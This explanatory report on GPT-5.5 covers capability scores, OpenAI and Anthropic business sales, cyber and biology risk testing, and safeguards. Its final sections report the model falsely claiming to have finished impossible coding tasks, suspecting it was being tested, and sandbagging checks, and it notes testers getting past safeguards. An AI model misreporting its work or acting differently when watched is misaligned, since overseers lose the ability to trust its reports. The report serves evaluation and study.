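Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-5.5 as a fixed point of comparison in AA-Briefcase, one of the index's tests, which gives models weeks-long office projects with thousands of files. The score of GPT-5.5 at medium effort is set to 1000, which counts as 25 out of 100 in the index. GPT-5.5 at high effort is also one of the three models that check the submitted work against a list of requirements.

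### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has a different way to compare models that took different tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score on that test is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the scores it has collected. When a new and harder test appears, models that also took older tests show how hard it is, and nobody has to rescore the older models on it.

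Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026.

| Model | Capabilities index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
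| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 143.6 | 141.6 to 146.2 |

GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 in April, about three points above GPT-5.4 Pro, and held it until Fable 5 appeared in June. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in 2024. On that trend, a score of 161.7 was due in early June, so GPT-5.5 Pro came about six weeks early, which is well within the usual scatter. It was a strong release, but it doesn't suggest that progress had suddenly sped up.

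In Epoch AI's figures, standard GPT-5.5 also scores about a point above Opus 4.8, which had overtaken it for first place on the Intelligence Index. Both gaps are small enough that the order could easily depend on which tests are used. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7, its rival at launch, is clearer at 2.7 points, or about ten weeks of progress at the usual rate.

GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default in May and was the version most people used, has the lowest score in the table. It scores 15 points below GPT-5.5, a gap equal to more than a year of progress. Its score is close to that of Claude Opus 4 (143.0), which Anthropic released in May 2025.

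## Did GPT-5.5 help OpenAI win business customers from Anthropic?

GPT-5.5 probably helped OpenAI sell more to businesses, but there is no sign that it won many customers away from Anthropic. In the two months after the release, the share of US businesses paying OpenAI hardly changed, while Anthropic's share rose by about four percentage points. OpenAI's business revenue roughly doubled between April and August, though several other changes in those months could explain much of the growth.

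### The contest in April 2026

Both companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. Anthropic (2026) announced on April 6 that its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as in February. OpenAI's run rate was about $25 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026).

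The gap in business sales was wider. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026) that businesses supplied more than 40% of the company's revenue. AlgeriaTech's *The Fastest Revenue Ramp in AI History* puts Anthropic's business share at about 80%. On those figures, Anthropic was selling to businesses at a rate of about $24 billion a year, and OpenAI at a little over $10 billion.

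On launch day, OpenAI told Goldman that ChatGPT had 9 million paying business users and Codex had 4 million active users. Both figures are numbers of people, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's 1,000 large customers, which are companies. Anthropic gave no user count for Claude Code in its April announcement.

Codex was already growing fast before GPT-5.5. According to Fortune (2026), it had 1.6 million weekly users in early March, more than three times as many as before GPT-5.3-Codex came out a month earlier. It reached 3 million by April 8. Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reports that it added the next million in two weeks, just before GPT-5.5's launch.

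### What OpenAI offered businesses

Two weeks before the launch, Dresser described a plan for a "unified AI superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and a browser that agents can operate. Employees would work with agents in it all day. A second product, Frontier, would let a company build and manage its agents across all its systems. Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as Frontier customers, and Goldman Sachs among the new buyers of OpenAI's products. All of them had signed up before GPT-5.5 was released.

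GPT-5.5 suited this plan because OpenAI sold it for office work as well as programming. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, claims it can navigate your messy prompts* (2026) called the release a key step in making Codex part of everyday work. OpenAI said nearly 200 early-access partners had given feedback on real uses. It also said that more than 85% of its own staff used Codex every week, and that its finance team had used it to review 24,771 tax forms, finishing two weeks faster than the year before.

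The Bank of New York tested GPT-5.5 alongside early versions of rival models, including Anthropic's. Leigh-Ann Russell, the bank's chief information officer, praised GPT-5.5's "really impressive hallucination resistance" and said better accuracy would help the bank expand more than 220 uses of AI. The praise is surprising because GPT-5.5 had a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, although a bank can give the model documents to work from. Russell didn't say which model the bank preferred overall, or whether it moved any work from Claude.

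OpenAI's models also became easier to buy. In early April, Anthropic could still say that Claude was the only frontier model on all three of the largest cloud platforms, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Many companies prefer to buy through a cloud provider they already have a contract with, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these providers' marketplaces, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business on April 28, five days after launching GPT-5.5 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex at Four Million*). *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (Sacra, 2026) lists Google Cloud as another new outlet.

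### How many businesses paid each company

The best public record of which AI developers businesses pay comes from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company. Its AI Index reports the share of its customers that paid each developer in a given month. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* gives the January figures, and its *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* gives the first April figures. Ramp then changed its method in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), which gives the May results. Figures for later months come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

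| Month in 2026 | Paid OpenAI | Paid Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January, old method | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April, old method | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| April, new method | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| May | 39.5% | 41.0% |
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Ramp's finding that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in workplace AI adoption in April drew a lot of attention. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) noted that investors would watch this measure as both companies prepared to go public. GPT-5.5 was on sale for only the last week of April, so it had little chance to affect the result.

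The new method seems to change when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Ramp reported that OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points in May and Anthropic's rose by 2.5. Subtracting those changes from the May figures gives the second April row, in which OpenAI is still ahead by about a point. Ramp described Anthropic as "remaining the leader" in May, but by its revised figures Anthropic took the lead that month, GPT-5.5's first full month on sale.

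Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had given several reasons to expect OpenAI to gain on Anthropic: Claude had outages and strict usage limits, customers worried about its cost, and switching to Codex was easy. Ramp wondered in *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) whether GPT-5.5 and free Codex offers would "turn the tide for OpenAI," but by this measure they did not.

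OpenAI lost 3.6 points between January and April and almost nothing afterward, so GPT-5.5 may have stopped the decline. But the figures for the two periods come from different methods, and the change of method alone raised OpenAI's April figure by about seven points, twice the decline. Some of the customers OpenAI seemed to be losing may have been paying it in ways the old method missed.

### What the Ramp figures leave out

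Ramp's customers chose to use Ramp, so they are not a random sample of American businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the index covered more than 70,000 of them in June and more than 85,000 by autumn. Any payment during the month counts as adoption, so a bakery with one ChatGPT subscription counts as much as a software company that spends millions. Purchases through Amazon or Google may also be hard to attribute to Anthropic or OpenAI, which could lower both companies' shares.

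The index is also poorly suited to detecting partial switches like the one the SemiAnalysis engineers described, in which they moved some of their work to Codex but kept Claude. In May, Ramp reported that 52% of customers using either company used both. Combined with the April shares, this implies that about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were already paying OpenAI. If they all moved half their Claude work to GPT-5.5, neither company's adoption figure would change.

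Spending figures would be better, but Ramp has published few that separate the two companies. Its July figures allow a rough comparison. Claude Fable 5 made up 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models, GPT-5.6 Sol made up 23% of spending on OpenAI's, and Ramp's customers spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on Sol. Total spending on Anthropic's models was therefore about 1.5 times the total for OpenAI's (0.75 × 23 / 11.4), although the gap in adoption was less than four points. These figures come from a smaller group of customers that leans toward technology companies. There is no matching figure for April, so they can't show whether GPT-5.5 had narrowed the gap in spending.

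Surveys of companies are even less useful here. Benaich cites one by the consulting firm McKinsey, which questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and early June. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. That figure covers AI from any developer, so it can't show whether businesses moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

### Revenue before and after

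| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Run rate, early April 2026 | About $25 billion | Over $30 billion |
| Run rate, summer | Over $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
| Run rate, autumn | About $50 billion | $81 billion (October 31) |
| Revenue, first quarter | Nearly $6 billion | About $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | About $10 billion | $16.8 billion |

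The summer run rates come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and Anthropic's October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's end-of-2025 run rate is Sacra's estimate, and its first-quarter revenue comes from The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. Anthropic's first-quarter revenue is calculated from two sources. Nolan reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the third quarter's $16.8 billion was 45% more than the second's, which puts the second quarter at about $11.6 billion and the first at about $4.7 billion.

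OpenAI's figures show faster growth after April, especially from businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reports that in August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that business revenue had passed consumer revenue, months earlier than planned. Business revenue was therefore more than half of $40 billion a year, or at least $20 billion, which is about twice the April rate. This is the strongest evidence that GPT-5.5 helped, since it was OpenAI's best model for about half of that period.

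Anthropic's growth did not slow sharply in the same months, as it should have if those sales had come at Anthropic's expense. The company added about $35 billion to its run rate between early April and the end of July, or roughly $9 billion a month, compared with $11 billion in the month before. Growth clearly slowed only later, after newer models had replaced GPT-5.5, when Anthropic added about $16 billion from August to October.

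Run rates call for some caution because companies choose when to announce them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reported that the figure later came down to about $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The lower figure is much more consistent with revenue of $10 billion for the quarter.

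### Could GPT-5.5 have caused the growth?

Some of the new revenue may have come from existing customers paying more, since GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. OpenAI was also giving away Codex use, had just added computer use to the product, and could now sell through Amazon. Any of these could have raised sales even if the model had stayed the same.

Codex's user count fits this explanation better than it fits a sudden rush to GPT-5.5. Codex added a million weekly users in the two weeks before the launch, then took about six weeks to add the next million. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) announced on June 2 that Codex had passed 5 million weekly users. Growth slowed after GPT-5.5 arrived, although it might have slowed more without the new model. About 20% of users were now knowledge workers such as analysts, and their number was growing more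 than three times as fast as the number of developers. OpenAI had hoped for this, but the figures are its own and don't show how many users were paying or had come from Claude.

Anthropic's problems should have made OpenAI's task easier. Claude Code's bugs had lasted until April 20, and Claude's outages and usage limits annoyed customers at about the time GPT-5.5 came out. Anthropic responded by resetting everyone's limits and signing a deal with SpaceX for more computing power. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) noted that OpenAI could offer Codex without such limits. Customers who left over usage limits may have wanted any good model that was available, so GPT-5.4 might have kept some of them too.

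The effects of other events are harder to judge. OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon led some consumers to boycott ChatGPT in March, while Anthropic's prospectus lists its legal fight with the Pentagon as a risk. Neither event's effect on business sales has been measured. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 five weeks after GPT-5.5, and Fable 5 in June. The US government briefly blocked Fable 5, but Anthropic probably lost little business as a result, since even in July the model accounted for only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers bought.

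None of these figures isolates GPT-5.5's effect. Isolating it would require tracking the same companies' spending on each model before and after April 23, ideally with a comparison group that couldn't use GPT-5.5. Summerville's study of OpenRouter customers came closest in design, but it covered only customers who had mostly used GPT-5.4, so it couldn't detect anyone leaving Claude. GPT-5.6 complicates any comparison from July onward. Blake credits OpenAI's third-quarter business growth to coding tools, GPT-5.6 Sol and a product called ChatGPT Work.

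### The contest in late 2026

OpenAI did better against Anthropic in the autumn. Kharazian's October figures imply that OpenAI's adoption rose by about 0.8 percentage points in September while Anthropic's stayed flat. In October, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's grew by 0.5%. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter because customers disliked its Opus models, Fable raised concerns about data retention, and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic still has more business customers on Ramp and much higher revenue.

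Both companies depend heavily on a small number of buyers. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue the two companies get from Ramp's customers, and Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its total revenue in the first nine months of the year. Winning or losing a customer that size would matter more to Anthropic than thousands of small subscriptions.

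Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, but much of that work can run on cheap models. The average price customers paid per token fell by 21% in a month. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid a third seller, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, up 2.2 points from September.

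## How dangerous did testers find its capabilities?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for both cybersecurity and biology, one level below the top of its scale. The model sometimes took over an entire simulated company network by itself, starting from inside and facing no defenders. In OpenAI's tests on well-protected real software, it found flaws but never produced a complete working attack. It did better than most experts on one demanding test of laboratory troubleshooting.

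### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company rates dangerous capabilities. It covers only severe harm, on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model rated High could make an existing danger considerably worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must stop development until it has worked out what they should be.

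| Area | High | Critical | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | High |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Attacks well-protected systems in new ways without people guiding it | High |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research | Below High |

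OpenAI grades its own models. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A High rating can be a precaution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls it a conservative position that early warning signs can trigger. (Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers.)

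A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened (well-protected) critical systems. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a way to take advantage of a flaw. A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

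The line between High and Critical is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI earlier explained that High includes models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A model that can break into one well-defended system might therefore be High, while one that can break into many without help is Critical, but the policy doesn't define "many".

### The cyber tests

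OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The model got 16 attempts at each scenario and passed if it succeeded at least once. GPT-5.5 passed 14, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The scenarios that only GPT-5.5 passed include one that temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defenses at once. OpenAI attributes the improvement to persistence.

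This scoring is generous. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − *p*)^16.

A model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts would pass 56% of such scenarios, and one that succeeds on 10% would pass 81%. The 14 passes show what GPT-5.5 could do occasionally, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed.

Irregular measured reliability more directly with *CyScenarioBench*, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Isolated tasks miss how each stage depends on the last. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 challenges at least once, and GPT-5.4 solved 5. The average success rate rose much more, from 9% to 26%. If each challenge counts equally, then on the challenges each model solved, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 41% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in about 20%, which makes GPT-5.5 about twice as reliable. The cost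 of each success fell by a factor of 2.7.

In VulnLMP, its most open-ended test, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 access to the source code of widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, and a harness that let it follow many leads at once for days. Most crashes are harmless, so OpenAI treated a crash only as a lead. A finding counted as more only if it was reproducible and passed checks by a separate verifier.

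GPT-5.5 kept searching for several days, reproduced crashes and explained their causes. Its best runs found credible security flaws, and in some cases it gained limited control over a program, but it never turned these results into a complete working attack. OpenAI says the model searched widely enough but lacked judgment about which leads deserved more work and how to turn them into something usable.

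These results could understate the model's capabilities if it deliberately underperformed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no such underperformance in its own tests, according to OpenAI.

### Was it really below Critical?

VulnLMP is the best evidence for OpenAI's rating because it used hardened real software, the kind of target the threshold covers. The simulated networks had known weaknesses built in, so success there is little evidence that the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

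But a failed search is limited evidence that a model can't do something. The system card doesn't state how many programs OpenAI searched or how much computing power it used, and it says the tests set only a lower bound on the model's abilities. A better harness or a longer search might have produced a working attack.

Later evidence suggests that GPT-5.5 was closer to the threshold than the VulnLMP result implied. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on current software and devices with no planted flaws. The new model found and exploited serious zero-days in several of them, including a widely used database server and current phones from a major manufacturer. Irregular added that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of the flaws found, so the ability was "already present in the prior generation".

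The rating still seems right. Identifying a flaw is easier than exploiting it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Irregular judged slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, solved only 19 of the 197 challenges and had clear limitations against hardened targets. A model with that record can't reliably break into many critical systems by itself, but it can find dangerous flaws in some of them that a skilled person could exploit.

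### Taking over a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 before release on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 1 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed all of them. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10.

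AISI's post doesn't explain the difference, and chance alone could account for it. In ten attempts, a model with a fixed success rate of 20% would have a 38% chance of succeeding at most once and a 32% chance of succeeding at least three times.

The two results may also come from different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Testers often work with a checkpoint that differs slightly from the version customers get. A later checkpoint can be noticeably better. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

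Results also depend on the token budget, because an agent that runs out of tokens partway through an attack fails even if it was making progress. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and GPT-5.5's results were still improving at that limit. Extra tokens did little for older models, which tended to lose track of their work or get stuck. AISI and Irregular found that frontier models since November 2025 have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

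Six of AISI's shorter cyber tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved all six on every attempt.

Even 100 million tokens would not cost an attacker much. They would cost $500 at GPT-5.5's standard input price, and caching could cut that a great deal, although output tokens cost more. Ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success if each had a 10% chance of succeeding, and a 97% chance if each had a 30% chance.

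That calculation works only if failure has no consequences, as on AISI's range. Nobody was watching the network, it had no defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. On a well-run network, a clumsy first attempt could lead the staff to shut the attacker out and fix the weakness.

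AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small company networks on its own if they had weak security and the attacker was already inside. Many small organizations probably have networks like that, so the finding is serious, though it doesn't extend to banks or power companies.

### Compared with Claude Mythos Preview

The next table combines the system card, AISI's May post and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

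| AISI test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks, average success | 66.7% | 73% | No figure |
| The Last Ones | 1 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system | Not solved | Not solved | 3 of 10 |

The two models performed about equally well on single tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, the highest figure AISI had recorded, though its margin of error was 12.9 points. GPT-5.4 had solved 71.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 and GPT-5.4 would have solved 15.

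Mythos Preview seems to have been better than GPT-5.5 at long attacks. Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to establish this, but a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Anthropic had also reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in real software. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 were much more modest, although the two companies didn't search the same programs with the same resources.

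The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models in cooperation with their developers, was less impressed. Its experts found GPT-5.5 only marginally more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex on the cyber tasks they tried, even though it beat OpenAI's earlier models on CAISI's benchmarks.

### Biology

OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.4 as High in biology, so the rating was not new. Several tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, which scientists often learn from experience and never write down. A novice who follows published instructions may fail without it.

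TroubleshootingBench tests this knowledge with 52 procedures that scientists with PhDs had used in their own labs. The scientists wrote three questions about each procedure, each describing a failed result caused by a realistic mistake that the model had to find and correct. The procedures are not available online, so a model can't answer from memory. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its baseline. GPT-5.5 scored about 50%, while GPT-5.4 had scored about 36%.

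That is a large improvement, and it put GPT-5.5 well above the score needed to rank in the top fifth of the experts. The test covers several fields, including virology and genetics, so some experts may have answered questions outside their specialty. The model also had a written description of the result of each mistake, whereas a novice in a real lab might not notice the important detail.

Other biology results were mixed. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on a set of 350 virology questions but scored below the experts' 54% on questions about published procedures. It did poorly on design tasks, showing minimal ability to pick out the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target and doing much worse than a free software tool at designing DNA sequences.

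GPT-5.5's help with troubleshooting could matter to a novice trying to reproduce a known threat, but the model mostly lacked the design skills needed to create a new one. This is a reason to rate it High but not Critical.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints in early April with the content filters off. The later checkpoint beat every human expert score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. On tests that required a series of actions, it did well but no better than models already on the market. It refused so often on one of these tests that the result was hard to interpret. In conversation, the model usually recognized dangerous requests and gave only brief, general answers. SecureBio still concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was a critical biosecurity concern.

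CAISI and other US government experts tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biologists in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found that it was not broadly more helpful than a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had made without the usual refusals. This is compatible with SecureBio's conclusion because CAISI measured the change since GPT-5, while SecureBio was worried about the level of ability, much of which earlier models may already have had.

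### Could it speed up AI research?

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was not close to the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the test most favorable to the model, it had to build machine-learning systems for 30 past competitions. It did well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 37% of them, up from 23% for GPT-5.4.

The other tests showed less progress. One used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, the highest so far but not significantly better than GPT-5.4's. It was less reliable on the bugs that had taken people longest. The hardest test had 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.5 solved about 2% of these, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

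These low scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 couldn't replace a skilled research engineer, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's threshold, which concerns how much the model helps researchers. A model can save people a lot of time without solving the hardest problems alone, and GPT-5.5 had helped OpenAI's engineers improve the software that serves it. A better test would compare how fast researchers work with and without the model.

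### The safeguards

Testers measured most of these dangerous abilities with some protections removed. OpenAI put four layers of protection between the public and GPT-5.5's cyber skills:

1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that clearly help with unauthorized or destructive actions.
2. Automated monitors check conversations as they happen. A fast classifier picks out those about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides how dangerous a response is and blocks it if necessary.
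3. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitors. It can restrict them, suspend them or ban them, and people carry out some of the reviews.
4. Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified security workers more freedom to use the model's advanced skills.

OpenAI added the fourth layer because it often can't tell from a single request who is asking or why. A company checking its own software and a criminal planning to break into it may ask for exactly the same thing. Advisers told OpenAI that ordinary users should still get help with much of this work on their own software or open-source projects. OpenAI reserved the riskiest forms, such as large automated searches for flaws, for people whose identity it had checked. Organizations that defend critical infrastructure could also apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of the older model.

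Outside experts got past the safeguards in testing before release. OpenAI then strengthened them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

Legitimate users also paid a price. OpenAI warned that some might find the stricter monitors "annoying initially" while the company adjusted them.

### Broad release or restricted release?

Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to anyone who paid. OpenAI argued that strong cyber skills will spread widely whatever any one company does, so defenders should get them quickly.

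The case for broad release is strongest for organizations that would never be on a list of 50. AISI's results suggest that small, poorly protected networks are most at risk, and their owners are unlikely to be Anthropic's partners. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 helped novices and moderately skilled people most, which could include an overworked administrator who is the only one at a small company.

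Novice attackers get the same help if they can get past the safeguards. Attackers can also use it faster, because defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get everyone to install the fix. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found a fix that a software project had published 55 minutes before the test began. Within five hours of that publication, the model had produced a working attack on the version people were still using. The project released the fixed version four days later. Restricted release gives defenders a head start, but it can't protect people who don't install the fixes.

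Anthropic's and OpenAI's release policies were more alike than they looked. Anthropic sold Opus 4.7 to everyone after trying to limit its hacking skills, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. GPT-5.5 seems to have been less capable than Mythos Preview at long attacks, which made selling it easier to justify. OpenAI's willingness to release it widely partly depended on this lower capability, since the company at first restricted the stronger GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

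### The first Critical rating

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cybersecurity to GPT-6 Astra, four months after releasing GPT-5.5. It announced the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built complete working attacks on both. GPT-5.5 had failed to do this in VulnLMP.

The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It released the model on September 3 but initially offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also began using tools to monitor all of Astra's work for signs that the model was acting without authorization.

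Outside tests found a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range than The Last Ones, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The network still had no active defenders, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI nevertheless considered the result consistent with a Critical rating for both models.

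## How honest and well-behaved was it?

GPT-5.5's factual claims were false less often than GPT-5.4's, but in one test it was four times as likely to lie about having finished an impossible programming task. When OpenAI replayed real coding sessions with both models, GPT-5.5 misbehaved in minor ways slightly more often, and serious misbehavior was equally rare in both. The good results call for some caution because the model often suspected it was being tested.

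### Factual errors

OpenAI measured factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. It reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. The figures differ because GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer.

If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is

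1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose GPT-5.4 made 20 claims per answer and got 5% of them wrong. About 64% of its answers would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 got 23% fewer claims wrong, its error rate would be 3.85%, and with 20 claims per answer only 54% of its answers would contain an error. With 25 claims per answer, the figure goes back up to 62%, which is about 3% below GPT-5.4's. (This example treats the 23% as a cut in wrong claims. A literal 23% rise in accuracy would be possible only if GPT-5.4 had got nearly a fifth of its claims wrong.)

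In this example, each answer contains five more correct claims but still about one wrong one. That helps a reader who wants detail and will check it, but it doesn't do much for one who needs an answer with no mistakes. It also fits the AA-Omniscience results, where GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals but rarely declined to answer.

The flagged conversations are unusually error-prone, so these are not the rates an ordinary user would see. They may also make any new model look better than it is, because they include only cases where an older one failed. For this reason, Mowshowitz doubted that the result showed a general improvement. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a second measure, which counts how often a model repeats the mistake the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated these mistakes significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors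 overall.

### Sensitive conversations

GPT-5.5 did clearly worse than GPT-5.4 in simulated conversations about mental health, according to figures in the GPT-5.6 card. In these tests, a simulated user pressures the model over many turns, and OpenAI measures the share of replies that comply with its policies.

| Topic | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |
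| Emotional reliance on the model | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |

OpenAI built the tests around difficult cases, so the failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Mowshowitz objected that the tests check only whether a reply breaks a rule, not whether it helps the person.

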